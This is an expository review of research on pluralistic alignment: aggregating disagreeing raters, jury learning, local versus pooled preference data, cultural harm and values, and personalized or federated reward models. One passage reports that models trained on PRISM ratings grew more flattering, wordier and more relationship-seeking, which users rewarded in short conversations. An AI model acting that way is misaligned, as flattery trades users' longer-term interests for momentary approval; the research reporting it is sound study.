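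In one experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. In tests of a larger model with three other pairs of groups, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin answers to the original model's about 57% of the time, whether it judged by the majority's standards or the minority's. With a ten-to-one majority, it preferred the ordinary RLHF answers to the original model's 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the two-point difference for the majority could be due to chance.

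Protecting the minority did not make the answers worse for the majority in these tests, but that is possible only when some answers suit both groups. Neither reply in the town example does. MaxMin-RLHF would split its replies evenly between the two even if the devout made up 95% of the town, so it does not count each person equally. The developer also chooses the number of groups, which affects who is protected, because a faction gets full protection if it is treated as its own group and none if it is merged into a larger one.

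It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because Bradley–Terry fixes only the gaps between scores. One group's scores could all be higher than the other's even if that group is no better served, and training would then favor the other group. The even split in the table assumes that the two groups' scores are on the same scale, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for detecting toxic comments in which the person deploying it explicitly decides how much weight each group of raters gets. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The person deploying it sets the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men with a certain ethnic mix. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same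 makeup and takes the median result. It can also show which jurors would probably dissent, and find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset's usual labels implied and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for everyone.

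Unlike the other rules, jury learning makes the choice of weights visible, but it cannot be called neutral, because whoever allocates the seats can largely determine the verdict. The jurors also never deliberate or see the comment. A model predicts what they would have said, and a community's members might object to a verdict reached in their name this way. A designer can give a group any number of seats, but if the dataset has few raters from that group, the same few people will fill them.

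Predicting each person separately may also be unnecessary. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters by how often they agreed and trained on the groups' labels. This predicted subjective judgements better than majority labels or a separate model for every rater, and needed less computing. Like jury learning, the method was used to classify texts, so its effect on a chatbot's answers remains untested.

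### When several answers are acceptable

All these rules start from disagreements between raters, but people who prefer different answers may find both acceptable. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rule that rewards only the most popular answer discards the other, even if most people would accept it.

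To find out how often this happens, they collected discussions from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used the recurring topics to generate prompts about religion, language, work and government. Three language models each wrote one answer to every prompt. The researchers intended one answer to agree with the view in the prompt, one to disagree and one to weigh both sides, but the models often hedged instead. Twenty Malaysians from several ethnic groups marked answers as acceptable or not, with a short reason for each mark. They could accept all, some or none of the three answers. Three randomly assigned participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts.

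For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support, meaning that two or more participants accepted each one. A single-winner rule would keep only one of these answers. Chua and colleagues call the support for the discarded answers "hidden consensus" and argue that these answers can reflect legitimate cultural, historical or regional viewpoints.

However, participants accepted most of what they saw: 625 of 963 answers, or 64.9%. If every acceptance were an independent event with that probability, the chance that at least two of three participants accept a given answer would be

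3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ ≈ 0.717

and the chance that at least two of the three answers reach this level would be

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ ≈ 0.805

The 79% reported in the study is 85 of 107 prompts. If participants had accepted two-thirds of all answers independently and at random, the expected count would be about 86. On a stricter check, Chua and colleagues found 23 prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers, and random acceptance would produce about 20. The 79% therefore does not by itself show that participants shared distinct cultural viewpoints.

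Chance and a tie-breaking rule may also explain why the first answer, A, won most often even though B had the most acceptances overall. A was the single winner for 57 of the 107 prompts, B for 36 and C for 14. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing one winner distorts the pattern of support. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place. If participants accepted each answer independently at its overall rate, and ties went to whichever answer came first in the alphabet, A would win about 58 prompts, B 35 and C 14.

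To address the objection that some participants accepted answers indiscriminately, the appendix reports the share of each participant's acceptances that went to answers with majority support. The shares range from 71% to 100%, and were not noticeably lower for participants who accepted more answers. But the appendix also lacks a comparison with chance, and each participant's own vote counts towards the majority. Once she has accepted an answer, only one of the other two needs to accept it too, and at the overall acceptance rate this would happen about 88% of the time by chance.

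The written reasons are better evidence, because a random process would not produce them. In one of Chua and colleagues' four examples, participants accepted an answer that interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. In another, they valued an explanation of the tension between Malay as the national language and the language habits of private companies. These reasons draw on local knowledge. People anywhere could have given some of the other reasons, such as praise for an answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced principle with career and offered realistic options. Four examples chosen by the researchers cannot show how common the local reasons were.

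A larger study could test the cultural explanation directly. Several members of each ethnic or regional group would judge the same answers, to see whether people agree more within groups than between them. It would also include some deliberately poor answers, to measure how readily participants accept any answer. Chua and colleagues did not design their study for this. Some of their groups had only one member, and they explicitly avoided using ethnicity to predict preferences.

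Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable is still useful, because a forced choice doesn't show whether a rater found the rejected answer nearly as good or deeply offensive. Suppose most of the devout raters in the grieving user's town found the secular reply acceptable, and most of the others could accept the religious one. A model that gave either reply would then seldom upset anyone, and the choice of rule would matter much less. If each group found the other's reply offensive, the forced choices could still split 58 to 42, but by asking about acceptability the developer would discover the conflict before training a model on it.

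## How a model trained for one community performs for others

A developer often has a few ratings from the community it wants to serve and many more from other people. It can train on the local ratings alone, on all the ratings or on a mixture. The local ratings come from the right people, but there may be too few of them to show what those people prefer. A model that fits the community closely may also suit outsiders badly, and developers can measure both problems.

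### Local ratings, pooled ratings and mixtures

A simple calculation illustrates the problem of small samples. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share *p* of people in the grieving user's town who prefer the religious reply. With *n* independent ratings, the estimate has a standard error, or typical size of miss, of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a town is about evenly split between two answers, 100 local ratings estimate its preference with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Pooling 10,000 ratings from many communities reduces the standard error to 0.5 points, but the pool's average may differ from the town's. If they differ by 2 points, the pooled ratings still give a better estimate of the town's preference. The 100 local ratings do better only if the difference is more than about 5 points.

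The developer can also take a middle course called partial pooling, which uses a weighted average of the town's rate and the pool's. If *d* is the difference between the two and *s* is the standard error of the local ratings, the weight that minimises the typical error is

weight on local ratings = d² / (d² + s²)

The table applies this formula to 100 local ratings and ignores the pool's own small error. All errors are in percentage points.

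| Difference between town and pool | Error with local ratings only | Error with the pool only | Error with the best mixture | Weight on local ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 14% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 94% |

A developer does not know the difference in advance, but with ratings from many communities it can estimate how much they usually differ and use that figure instead. A town's own ratings then count for more as it supplies more of them. With a difference of 5 points, their weight rises from 50% at 100 ratings to 91% at 1,000.

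A hundred ratings from five people contain less information than one rating each from a hundred people. A reward model also has to learn many things at once, and a town may differ from the pool by 20 points on religious condolences but hardly at all on whether an answer is accurate.

The effect on outsiders can be much larger than the sampling error. Suppose 70% of the town and 40% of the rest of the country prefer the religious reply. If the original model gives both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal trained models would perform as follows.

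| Source of the ratings | Townspeople who get the reply they prefer | Other people who get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The town | 70% | 40% |
| The rest of the country | 31% | 60% |

For real chatbots, published studies usually fill in only part of such a table.

### Local and global harm

In one of the early experiments, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to avoid one kind of harm also protects people from another. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* distinguished global harm, which people recognise almost everywhere, from local harm, which they can recognise only if they know a particular culture or history. A request for help with suicide is an example of global harm. The paper's example of local harm is a question in Filipino that means "Why shouldn't the Badjao be educated?" The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education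 system has left out. A reader who doesn't know this could think the question odd but harmless, when it asks someone to justify their exclusion.

Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labelled each one as global or local. About a third were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. For each of six of the languages, the researchers then took 50 local and 50 global prompts and had a model write variations on them. Two models answered every prompt, and the training rewarded whichever answer GPT-4 chose as better. The native speakers therefore determined what the prompts were about but not which answers were rewarded.

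These safety examples made up about 15% of the training mix, and the rest were general. The researchers trained a small multilingual model, Aya 23 8B, to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO. The table shows how much the share of answers GPT-4 judged harmful fell compared with the original model.

| Safety examples used | Fall in local harm | Fall in global harm |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
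| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

Global examples reduced local harm more than four-fifths as much as local examples did, so much of what the model learned about harm was not specific to a culture. Local examples also worked better against global harm, which is more surprising. Perhaps learning to recognize subtle harm also helps a model recognize obvious harm, but that would not explain why adding global examples removed most of the advantage. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate preferred answers, without DPO, local examples cut local harm by 58.6% and global ones by 56.7%. The evidence that training transfers between the two kinds of harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that local data works better.

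The averages also hide an increase in local harm in French, which Aakanksha and colleagues do not explain. Harmful answers as a whole still fell in French, but by only 32.1%, compared with 79.0% in Arabic.

Native speakers checked a sample of answers from the models trained on both kinds of harm. They judged 30.5% of the final model's answers harmful, compared with 56.7% for the original model. GPT-4's figures were lower, at 14.4% and 30.8%. Training therefore reduced the share of harmful answers by 46% according to native speakers and 53% according to GPT-4. But the two agreed on only 79.7% of the final model's answers, which, given their different harm rates, implies that GPT-4 missed roughly three in five of the answers that native speakers considered harmful. If GPT-4 also missed harm when it chose the preferred answers, the training would have rewarded some answers that local people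 would reject. The native speakers did not judge the models trained on only one kind of harm, so the comparison between local and global examples depends entirely on GPT-4's ratings.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that training models on preferences created disparities between English dialects and in how the models represented opinions from and about different countries, but improved their abilities in several languages. A model can therefore become more useful to speakers of a language without moving closer to their opinions.

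### Pooled and local training compared

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, directly compared pooled and local training, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities on subjects such as history, personal finance, politics and video games. They took up to 5,000 comments from each community, half from the top 5% by votes and half from the bottom 70%. They trained some models on all the communities together and others on a single community, then had them predict which comments a community's members had voted up.

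Each score below is the fraction of the time a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one. Guessing would score 0.50. BERT and ModernBERT are small language models, and the other two are simpler statistical methods.

| Method | Trained on all 15 communities | Trained on one community (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
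| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The local models did slightly better than the pooled model with about a fifteenth of the data, which suggests that the communities reward different things. But the differences are small. With pooled training, ModernBERT improved on guessing by about 96% as much as it did with local training. Each local model had up to about 4,000 training comments. If the local models had only had a hundred each, the pooled model would probably have done better.

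Describing a community to a general chatbot worked less well than either kind of training. The best result, 0.62, came from GPT-4o when it was given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. With a basic prompt, chatbots rejected more than 80% of the comments members had liked. An analysis of GPT-4o's errors found that it often penalised swearing, short jokes and references only members would understand. It also sometimes overrated comments that sounded authoritative but did not meet the standards of expert communities such as AskHistorians.

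Votes are an imperfect measure of what a community values, because they also depend on when a comment appears and how many people see it. These comments date from 2016 and 2017. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this kind of predictor could act as a reward model, but they did not train a chatbot on the results. A model that ranks people's comments well may be less reliable at ranking answers that a chatbot has learned to optimise.

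### What native speakers' ratings add

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots using native speakers' judgements. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers helped assemble 3,490 questions about customs, proverbs, social norms and everyday life, then rated nine models' answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 10. When other native speakers rated a sample of the same answers, agreement (Krippendorff's α) was between 0.84 and 0.92, far higher than Ali and colleagues found for toxicity. People who share a culture may agree much more about whether an answer gets a custom right than about whether a remark is offensive.

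The researchers trained four small models with DPO and tested them on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer out of 10 by comparing it with a human-written answer. The table shows the scores before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
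| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that this training works better when a model already knows something about the culture. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama's do not, because Llama started almost as low as Mistral on Chinese culture and gained more than any other model. A further experiment with Japanese gives stronger support. A version of Llama with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.69 instead of 2.63, and the native speakers' ratings then raised this to 6.01, about a tenth of the gain from the text.

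General data also produced some of the gain from native speakers' ratings. For Arab culture, a machine-translated version of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset rated by AI, improved Llama as much as the native speakers' ratings did and gave Gemma more than four-fifths of the same gain. The translated dataset had about three times as many examples, however. For Chinese culture, the translated data slightly lowered Gemma's score, while the native speakers' ratings raised it. General ratings can evidently improve a model's answers about a culture, perhaps by making them clearer or more complete, but they do not do so reliably.

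Guo and colleagues also varied the subject of the training questions while keeping their number fixed. Llama did best on questions about the local culture when half the training examples concerned that culture and half concerned others. They report that mixing raised scores from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture. This resembles partial pooling, but the same native speakers rated the answers about every culture, so the experiment does not show that outsiders' ratings would help.

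### National values

The next two projects both used AI to turn the results of surveys about people's values into training examples. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 people online in Sri Lanka and kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that a majority endorsed. GPT-5 Mini then turned Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supported one of the values. The researchers fine-tuned three models on most of these scenarios, in English and Sinhala, along with 50,000 general examples in Sinhala.

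The test used 1,000 pairs of statements. For each pair, a model had to choose whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable in light of Sri Lankan values. The table shows accuracy across both languages and the share of answers that did not follow the required format.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unusable answers before | Unusable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
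| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.0% | 86.3% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 64.5% | 73.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.4% | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Part of the improvement came from learning the format. If unusable answers counted as wrong, the larger Qwen model was right in about 75% of its usable answers both before and after training. The smaller one still improved, from about 75% to 86%. (The researchers trained all of the smaller model's parameters, but only a small add-on for the other two.)

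Aya Expanse's accuracy fell after training, especially in Sinhala, where it dropped from 65.5% to 40.8%. It still wrote the best English explanations of any trained model. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain values, as the training examples did, without learning to choose between statements. They also think it may have needed different training settings. A community that builds a dataset for one model therefore can't assume it will improve another.

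The test may measure little that is distinctive to Sri Lanka. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% without this training, and many of the 40 values, such as health and determination, are common elsewhere. Telling models to apply Sri Lankan rather than universal values made less difference than the language of the question did. The dataset also leaves out some Sri Lankans. Tamil speakers could answer the survey in their own language, but the training examples and the test do not include Tamil. The majority rule removed any value that mattered a lot to a minority but little to everyone else.

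Agarwal and colleagues used their PLURAL dataset to train a separate model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The models moved closer to the countries' real cultural profiles but kept only about 18% of the variation between those profiles. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, instead of using DPO, raised this to 30%.

The training data contained much more information about countries than the models retained. A simple classifier could identify which of the five countries a survey participant came from 89% of the time using the person's original answers, and 78% of the time using the AI-written preference data, compared with 20% by chance. Most of the information was therefore lost after the researchers had built the dataset.

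If five models move closer to five different profiles but remain similar to each other, some of their improvement probably comes from a change they all share. Results for India support this: data based on invented personas, without survey answers, reduced the model's error by 7.0%, while the same amount of PLURAL data reduced it by 18.1%. More than a third of the gain could therefore be achieved without asking anyone in India about their values. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would help separate the local part of the improvement from the shared part.

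On average, the models moved closer to the national profiles on hierarchy, assertiveness and planning for the future, but hardly at all on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' existing safety training may have prevented a closer match there, because matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. If so, the developer's values on gender equality persisted despite training meant to replace them, which many people would welcome.

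A national profile also pools people with different values. One Japanese participant in their evaluation wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony and unity, but that they personally valued individual expression more. A model that matched Japan's average perfectly would have suited this person poorly.

### When an AI model judges local fit

GPT-4, which missed much of the harm that native speakers saw, is an older model. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested newer ones in *CuBEs*. They recruited five people in each of 12 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Germany and the United States, to judge whether a chatbot showed behaviours such as political bias, stereotyping or encouraging delusions. Each person judged 31 short scenarios covering 11 questions about where such a behaviour begins.

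One question was whether a chatbot endorses a belief when it helps with a practical task based on that belief. In a scenario for the Philippines, a user suspected *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The chatbot named medical causes first but agreed to help log a visit alongside the symptoms. Participants could say that the reply encouraged a delusion, partly encouraged it or did not encourage it.

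Majorities in all 12 countries gave the same answer to only one of the 11 questions. On four questions, majorities in some countries gave the opposite answer to majorities in others. For example, participants in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotyping than those elsewhere.

These differences may not all be cultural. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted the scenarios to each country, so people in different countries judged different texts. Five people are also too few to establish what a country thinks, particularly when they disagree. On a measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's α, participants from the same country scored 0.28 overall, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

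The researchers gave the same scenarios to four AI models. Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose as their judge, matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. The models' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did, as if the models were applying one typical standard everywhere. The models also agreed with people most in places where people agreed with one another. So when an AI judge disagrees with a community, the judge may be wrong, or the community may not have a single view.

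If an AI model used to measure local fit applies nearly the same standard everywhere, it may give another model no credit for moving towards a community's standard, or may even mark it down. The risk is smaller in Guo and colleagues' study, because GPT-4o compared each answer with one written by a person. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' scores.

### Which judgements carry over

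Reward models show a similar divide between safety and values. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models could pick the culturally appropriate answer out of four, for ten cultures with different languages. The leading models did consistently well on safety but worst on questions from the World Values Survey, where their scores varied considerably between cultures. Most of the models also relied more on superficial features, such as wording or an explicit mention of the culture, than on what the answer said about the culture.

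Judgements about harm therefore carry over best between communities. Training on global examples protected people against much local harm, and the reverse was also true. But this applies mainly to harm that an AI judge can detect. A community should still check the results itself, given the increase in local harm in French and the many harmful answers that only native speakers noticed.

Judgements of general quality also carry over fairly well. Models trained on 15 Reddit communities predicted each one's votes almost as accurately as models trained on that community alone. Translated general ratings sometimes improved answers about Arab culture as much as native speakers' ratings did. Knowledge of customs carries over less well, and ratings teach it poorly. For Japanese culture, additional Japanese text helped far more than native speakers' ratings.

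Values transfer least well from one community to another. The people in CuBEs often disagreed about what was acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues trained five models on separate national datasets, but the models were still much more alike than the countries themselves.

The best weight on local ratings therefore depends on the question as well as on how many ratings a community can supply. A developer that keeps one model for everyone, rather than separate or adjustable ones, can still collect different data for different purposes. For the grieving user's town, it could use pooled ratings to teach the model what is dangerous and local writing to teach it what people there say at a funeral. People in the town have time to give only a few ratings, so the developer could use those to teach the model whether a religious reply is welcome.

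## Building separate or adjustable models for different communities

If a developer keeps one model for everyone, some people in the grieving user's town will get a reply they would not have chosen. The developer could instead train a separate model for each community, or one model that adjusts its answers to the person using it. Either way, the developer has to decide what a model should do when people disagree.

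### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three ways for a model to serve people whose values differ.

A model has *Overton pluralism* if its response covers every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. The grieving user might read in such a response that some people find comfort in prayer, others prefer to talk to friends or a counsellor, and many need time before anything helps.

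A model has *steerable pluralism* if it faithfully reflects whatever perspective it is told to adopt. For example, it might offer a prayer for the dead to a user who has said she is Catholic, but would leave religion out for a user who has said she is an atheist.

A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of a town's residents would give a religious answer, the model gives one 70% of the time.

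Distributional pluralism does not suit the grieving user well. Suppose 70% of users want the religious reply and 30% want the secular one. A model that matches these proportions without knowing who is asking gives people the reply they want only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always giving the religious reply would satisfy 70%. Matching a population is more useful when the model stands in for it, for example when researchers test a survey on the model before surveying people.

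Overton pluralism removes the need to guess what a user wants, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen range of answers can create false balance between well-supported and fringe views. Someone in mourning may also not want an overview of ways to cope. A steerable model could in principle give everyone the reply they want, but it needs information about each user's perspective, and the developer must decide which perspectives to allow.

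### Telling real differences from noise

To adjust a model to different people, a developer needs to know who gave each rating and needs several ratings from each person. With one rating per person, a town that splits 70 to 30 looks the same whether its people have firm views or are undecided, each with a 70% chance of choosing the more popular answer. If everyone rates two similar pairs, people with firm views make the same choice both times, while undecided people do so only 58% of the time. An adjustable model would help the town with firm views but not the undecided one, where people don't differ in any lasting way that the model could learn.

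If the data do not record who gave each rating, a difference in ratings between a congregation and the rest of the town could come from one member who supplied half the congregation's ratings.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used the PRISM dataset, which records who gave each rating, to measure how much knowing the rater improves predictions of their ratings. He started with one reward model for everybody and then estimated how each of 1,394 people converted its scores into marks out of 100. Some people generally gave higher marks, and some used more of the scale. With the same conversion for everyone, predictions were off by about 25.5 points. Fitting a conversion to each person's ratings alone reduced this to 23.7, and partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, reduced it to 23.3.

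Demographic information could not replace these personal estimates. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics. After he corrected for the number of tests, the only clear relationship left was a weak one between gender and how high people's marks were overall, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variation. However, most of the improvement in Raj's predictions came from learning how generous each person was. His method makes different people's marks comparable but leaves the order of the answers essentially unchanged, so it cannot show that someone prefers religious replies.

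### A reward model for each group

The table compares the main designs for learning such preferences.

| Design | What goes in | What the developer trains | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for each group | Ratings labelled by group | One reward model per group | A chatbot for each group, or one chatbot trained on the combined scores |
| Learned description of each rater | Several ratings from each person or group | One reward model that also takes a description of the rater | Scores that adapt to a new user after a few choices |
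| Community models | Text or other data from each community | A small language model per community | An answer from a general model that consults them |
| Federated training | Scores that communities compute from data they keep | A preference predictor, then a chatbot | One chatbot for everyone |

Separate reward models are the simplest design. The developer trains one on each group's ratings in the usual way, and a group such as a congregation can then inspect its own model. But each model has only its own group's ratings to learn from, even for things nearly everyone agrees on, such as that a reply should be accurate. Training a reward model for each group also becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many groups, according to *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026).

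Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed sharing part of the work. A network trained on everyone's ratings describes each answer by a short list of features, and each rater has her own weights for them:

score for a rater = sum over features of (the rater's weight × the answer's value on that feature)

If two of the features were warmth and religious content, the network would detect both in the same way for a devout rater and a secular one, and only the weights on them would differ. (Real learned features rarely have such clear meanings.) A new rater then needs to give only enough ratings to estimate a few weights. This fails when something that matters to her is not among the features. If few people in the data care whether a condolence uses the traditional words of mourning, the network may never learn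 to detect those words, and no choice of weights can make up for that.

### One model that learns about each rater

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a reward model to adjust its scores to different kinds of rater. A second network, called an encoder, summarises several of a person's past choices as a list of numbers, *z*. The reward model scores each answer using both the answer and *z*, so r(a, z) and r(b, z) replace r(a) and r(b) in the Bradley–Terry formula.

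The developer trains the encoder and the reward model together to predict the person's other choices. The encoder produces a range of plausible values for *z*, and a penalty keeps that range close to a standard starting distribution unless the person's choices support a different one. After a new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder estimates her *z*, and the reward model adapts to her without further training and without anyone labeling her as a member of a group.

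Poddar and colleagues tested their method on pairs of answers that two simulated users disagreed about because one valued helpfulness and the other honesty. A standard reward model based on Llama 2 predicted the users' choices 47% of the time, about as well as guessing, while the new method reached 76%. With four simulated users and a smaller model, accuracy rose only from 53% to 61%. In their language experiments, the researchers tested reward models but did not train a chatbot on the scores.

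The method can also fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the reward model sometimes learns to ignore *z*, because the prompt and answer alone explain most choices and the information about the rater is noisy. The model then scores answers the same way for every rater. One check is to reverse all of a rater's choices and run the encoder again. If *z* barely changes, the encoder has learned nothing about that rater's preferences. Even when the encoder works, its estimates are uncertain for raters who have made few choices. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), two PRISM participants were both consistent, but the model's estimate was much less certain for the one with three recorded choices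 than for the one with 19.

Group preference optimization, which Zhao, Dang and Grover introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to groups. As Srewa and colleagues describe it, a small network trains on many groups by using a few of each group's answers to predict its others. It can then do the same for a new group. The network only predicts which of several fixed answers a group will choose, so a developer still needs another step to train a chatbot that writes its own answers.

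Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalized models on the people who had supplied the ratings. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers had trained a third on everyone's PRISM ratings with DPO, and a fourth on the same ratings with a learned description of each person.

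Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personal descriptions added only a marginal gain over pooled training. Pooled training may already adapt somewhat to different people. As Kirk and colleagues point out, different people ask different questions, so a model can learn which answers suit the people who tend to ask each question. The participants' preferences may also have changed in two years. Both trained models became more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, which people rewarded in short conversations but might regret later.

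The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted people's individual judgements much less accurately than their own earlier judgements did. This weakens the case for methods tested only on simulated users.

### Consulting community models

Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a general model and adds smaller models trained on material from particular communities. The general model can summarise their drafts for an Overton answer, or pick the draft that best fits a stated perspective. For a distributional answer, the developer averages the community models' predictions:

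probability of an answer = sum over communities of (community's weight × probability under its model)

A new community can join by training one small model, and people can see what each model contributed. But no weighting can represent a community that has no model, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) observe in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the developer divides people into communities. If there is one Christian model and one secular model, and each always gives its own kind of reply, the combined system gives a religious reply half the time. If the developer splits the Christian model into a Catholic and a Protestant one, that share rises to two-thirds, even though the views of the town's residents haven't changed.

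In an Overton answer, the general model also writes the final text. It might turn a local prayer into a polite condolence like one it would have written anyway, so community members would need to check the final text as well as their own model's draft.

### Ratings that stay with the community

Some communities may not want to give their ratings to a company, particularly if the ratings reveal religious or political views. In federated training, each community keeps its ratings and shares only what it computes from them.

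Srewa and colleagues use a predictor called PluralLLM, which they introduced in 2025. Each group trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them into one shared predictor. Given a few examples from a group's private data, this predictor estimates how that group would answer a new question. *APPA* then uses the predictor to train a chatbot. The chatbot writes answers on the server, which sends them to every group. Each group scores the answers locally, and the server combines the scores and updates the chatbot.

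Groups that the model has served badly so far count for more. If *h* is a running average of a group's past scores, then

group's weight ∝ exp((1 − h) / 0.1)

If two groups have averages of 0.7 and 0.8, their weights are 73% and 27%. This method always gives every group some influence, unlike a rule based only on the worst-off group.

In tests on survey questions, this method improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over simple averaging. With Gemma 2 2B, the match between the model's answers and national opinion averaged 0.861 out of 1 across countries and was 0.843 for the worst-served country. On one set of US questions, however, the smallest model averaged 0.780 with this method, lower than the 0.823 it averaged with a rule that considered only the worst-off group.

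These results come from multiple-choice questions, and PluralLLM supplied both the training scores and the targets for the final test. The results show that the chatbot learned to match PluralLLM's predictions, which may be wrong about a group. The method also produces one chatbot for everybody, so communities get more say in a compromise, but the chatbot cannot give devout and secular people different replies.

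Keeping the ratings local does not hide a community's overall preferences, because the server has to learn them to train on them. It also leaves each participant with little data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) found that when each participant had few ratings, the learned descriptions of raters became unstable or stopped distinguishing between people. Its remedy is to start each local estimate from the other participants' combined patterns, a form of partial pooling.

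### What researchers compare these models with

Calling a model pluralistic means little unless its developer says whose opinions it should match. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 studies available by 14 October 2026 and found that 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. Some studies made more than one comparison.

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
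|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the eligible studies checked whether an Overton answer covered the views that people in a particular country or subgroup considered reasonable. An answer that covers a broad range of views among Americans as a whole might still leave out a view common in one congregation.

The choice of comparison matters because errors for different groups can cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80% choose an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swapped the two rates would still match the overall rate of 50% exactly, even though in the grieving user's town it would usually offer prayers to atheists.

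*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on much smaller groups, using 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a description of a community and about four comments, a model had to choose the comment that members liked best. DeepSeek-V3 did best, at 40%, followed by GPT-4o at 39%, while a small Llama model scored 30%. Guessing would give about 25%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, and votes are as imperfect a measure here as in VASTU.

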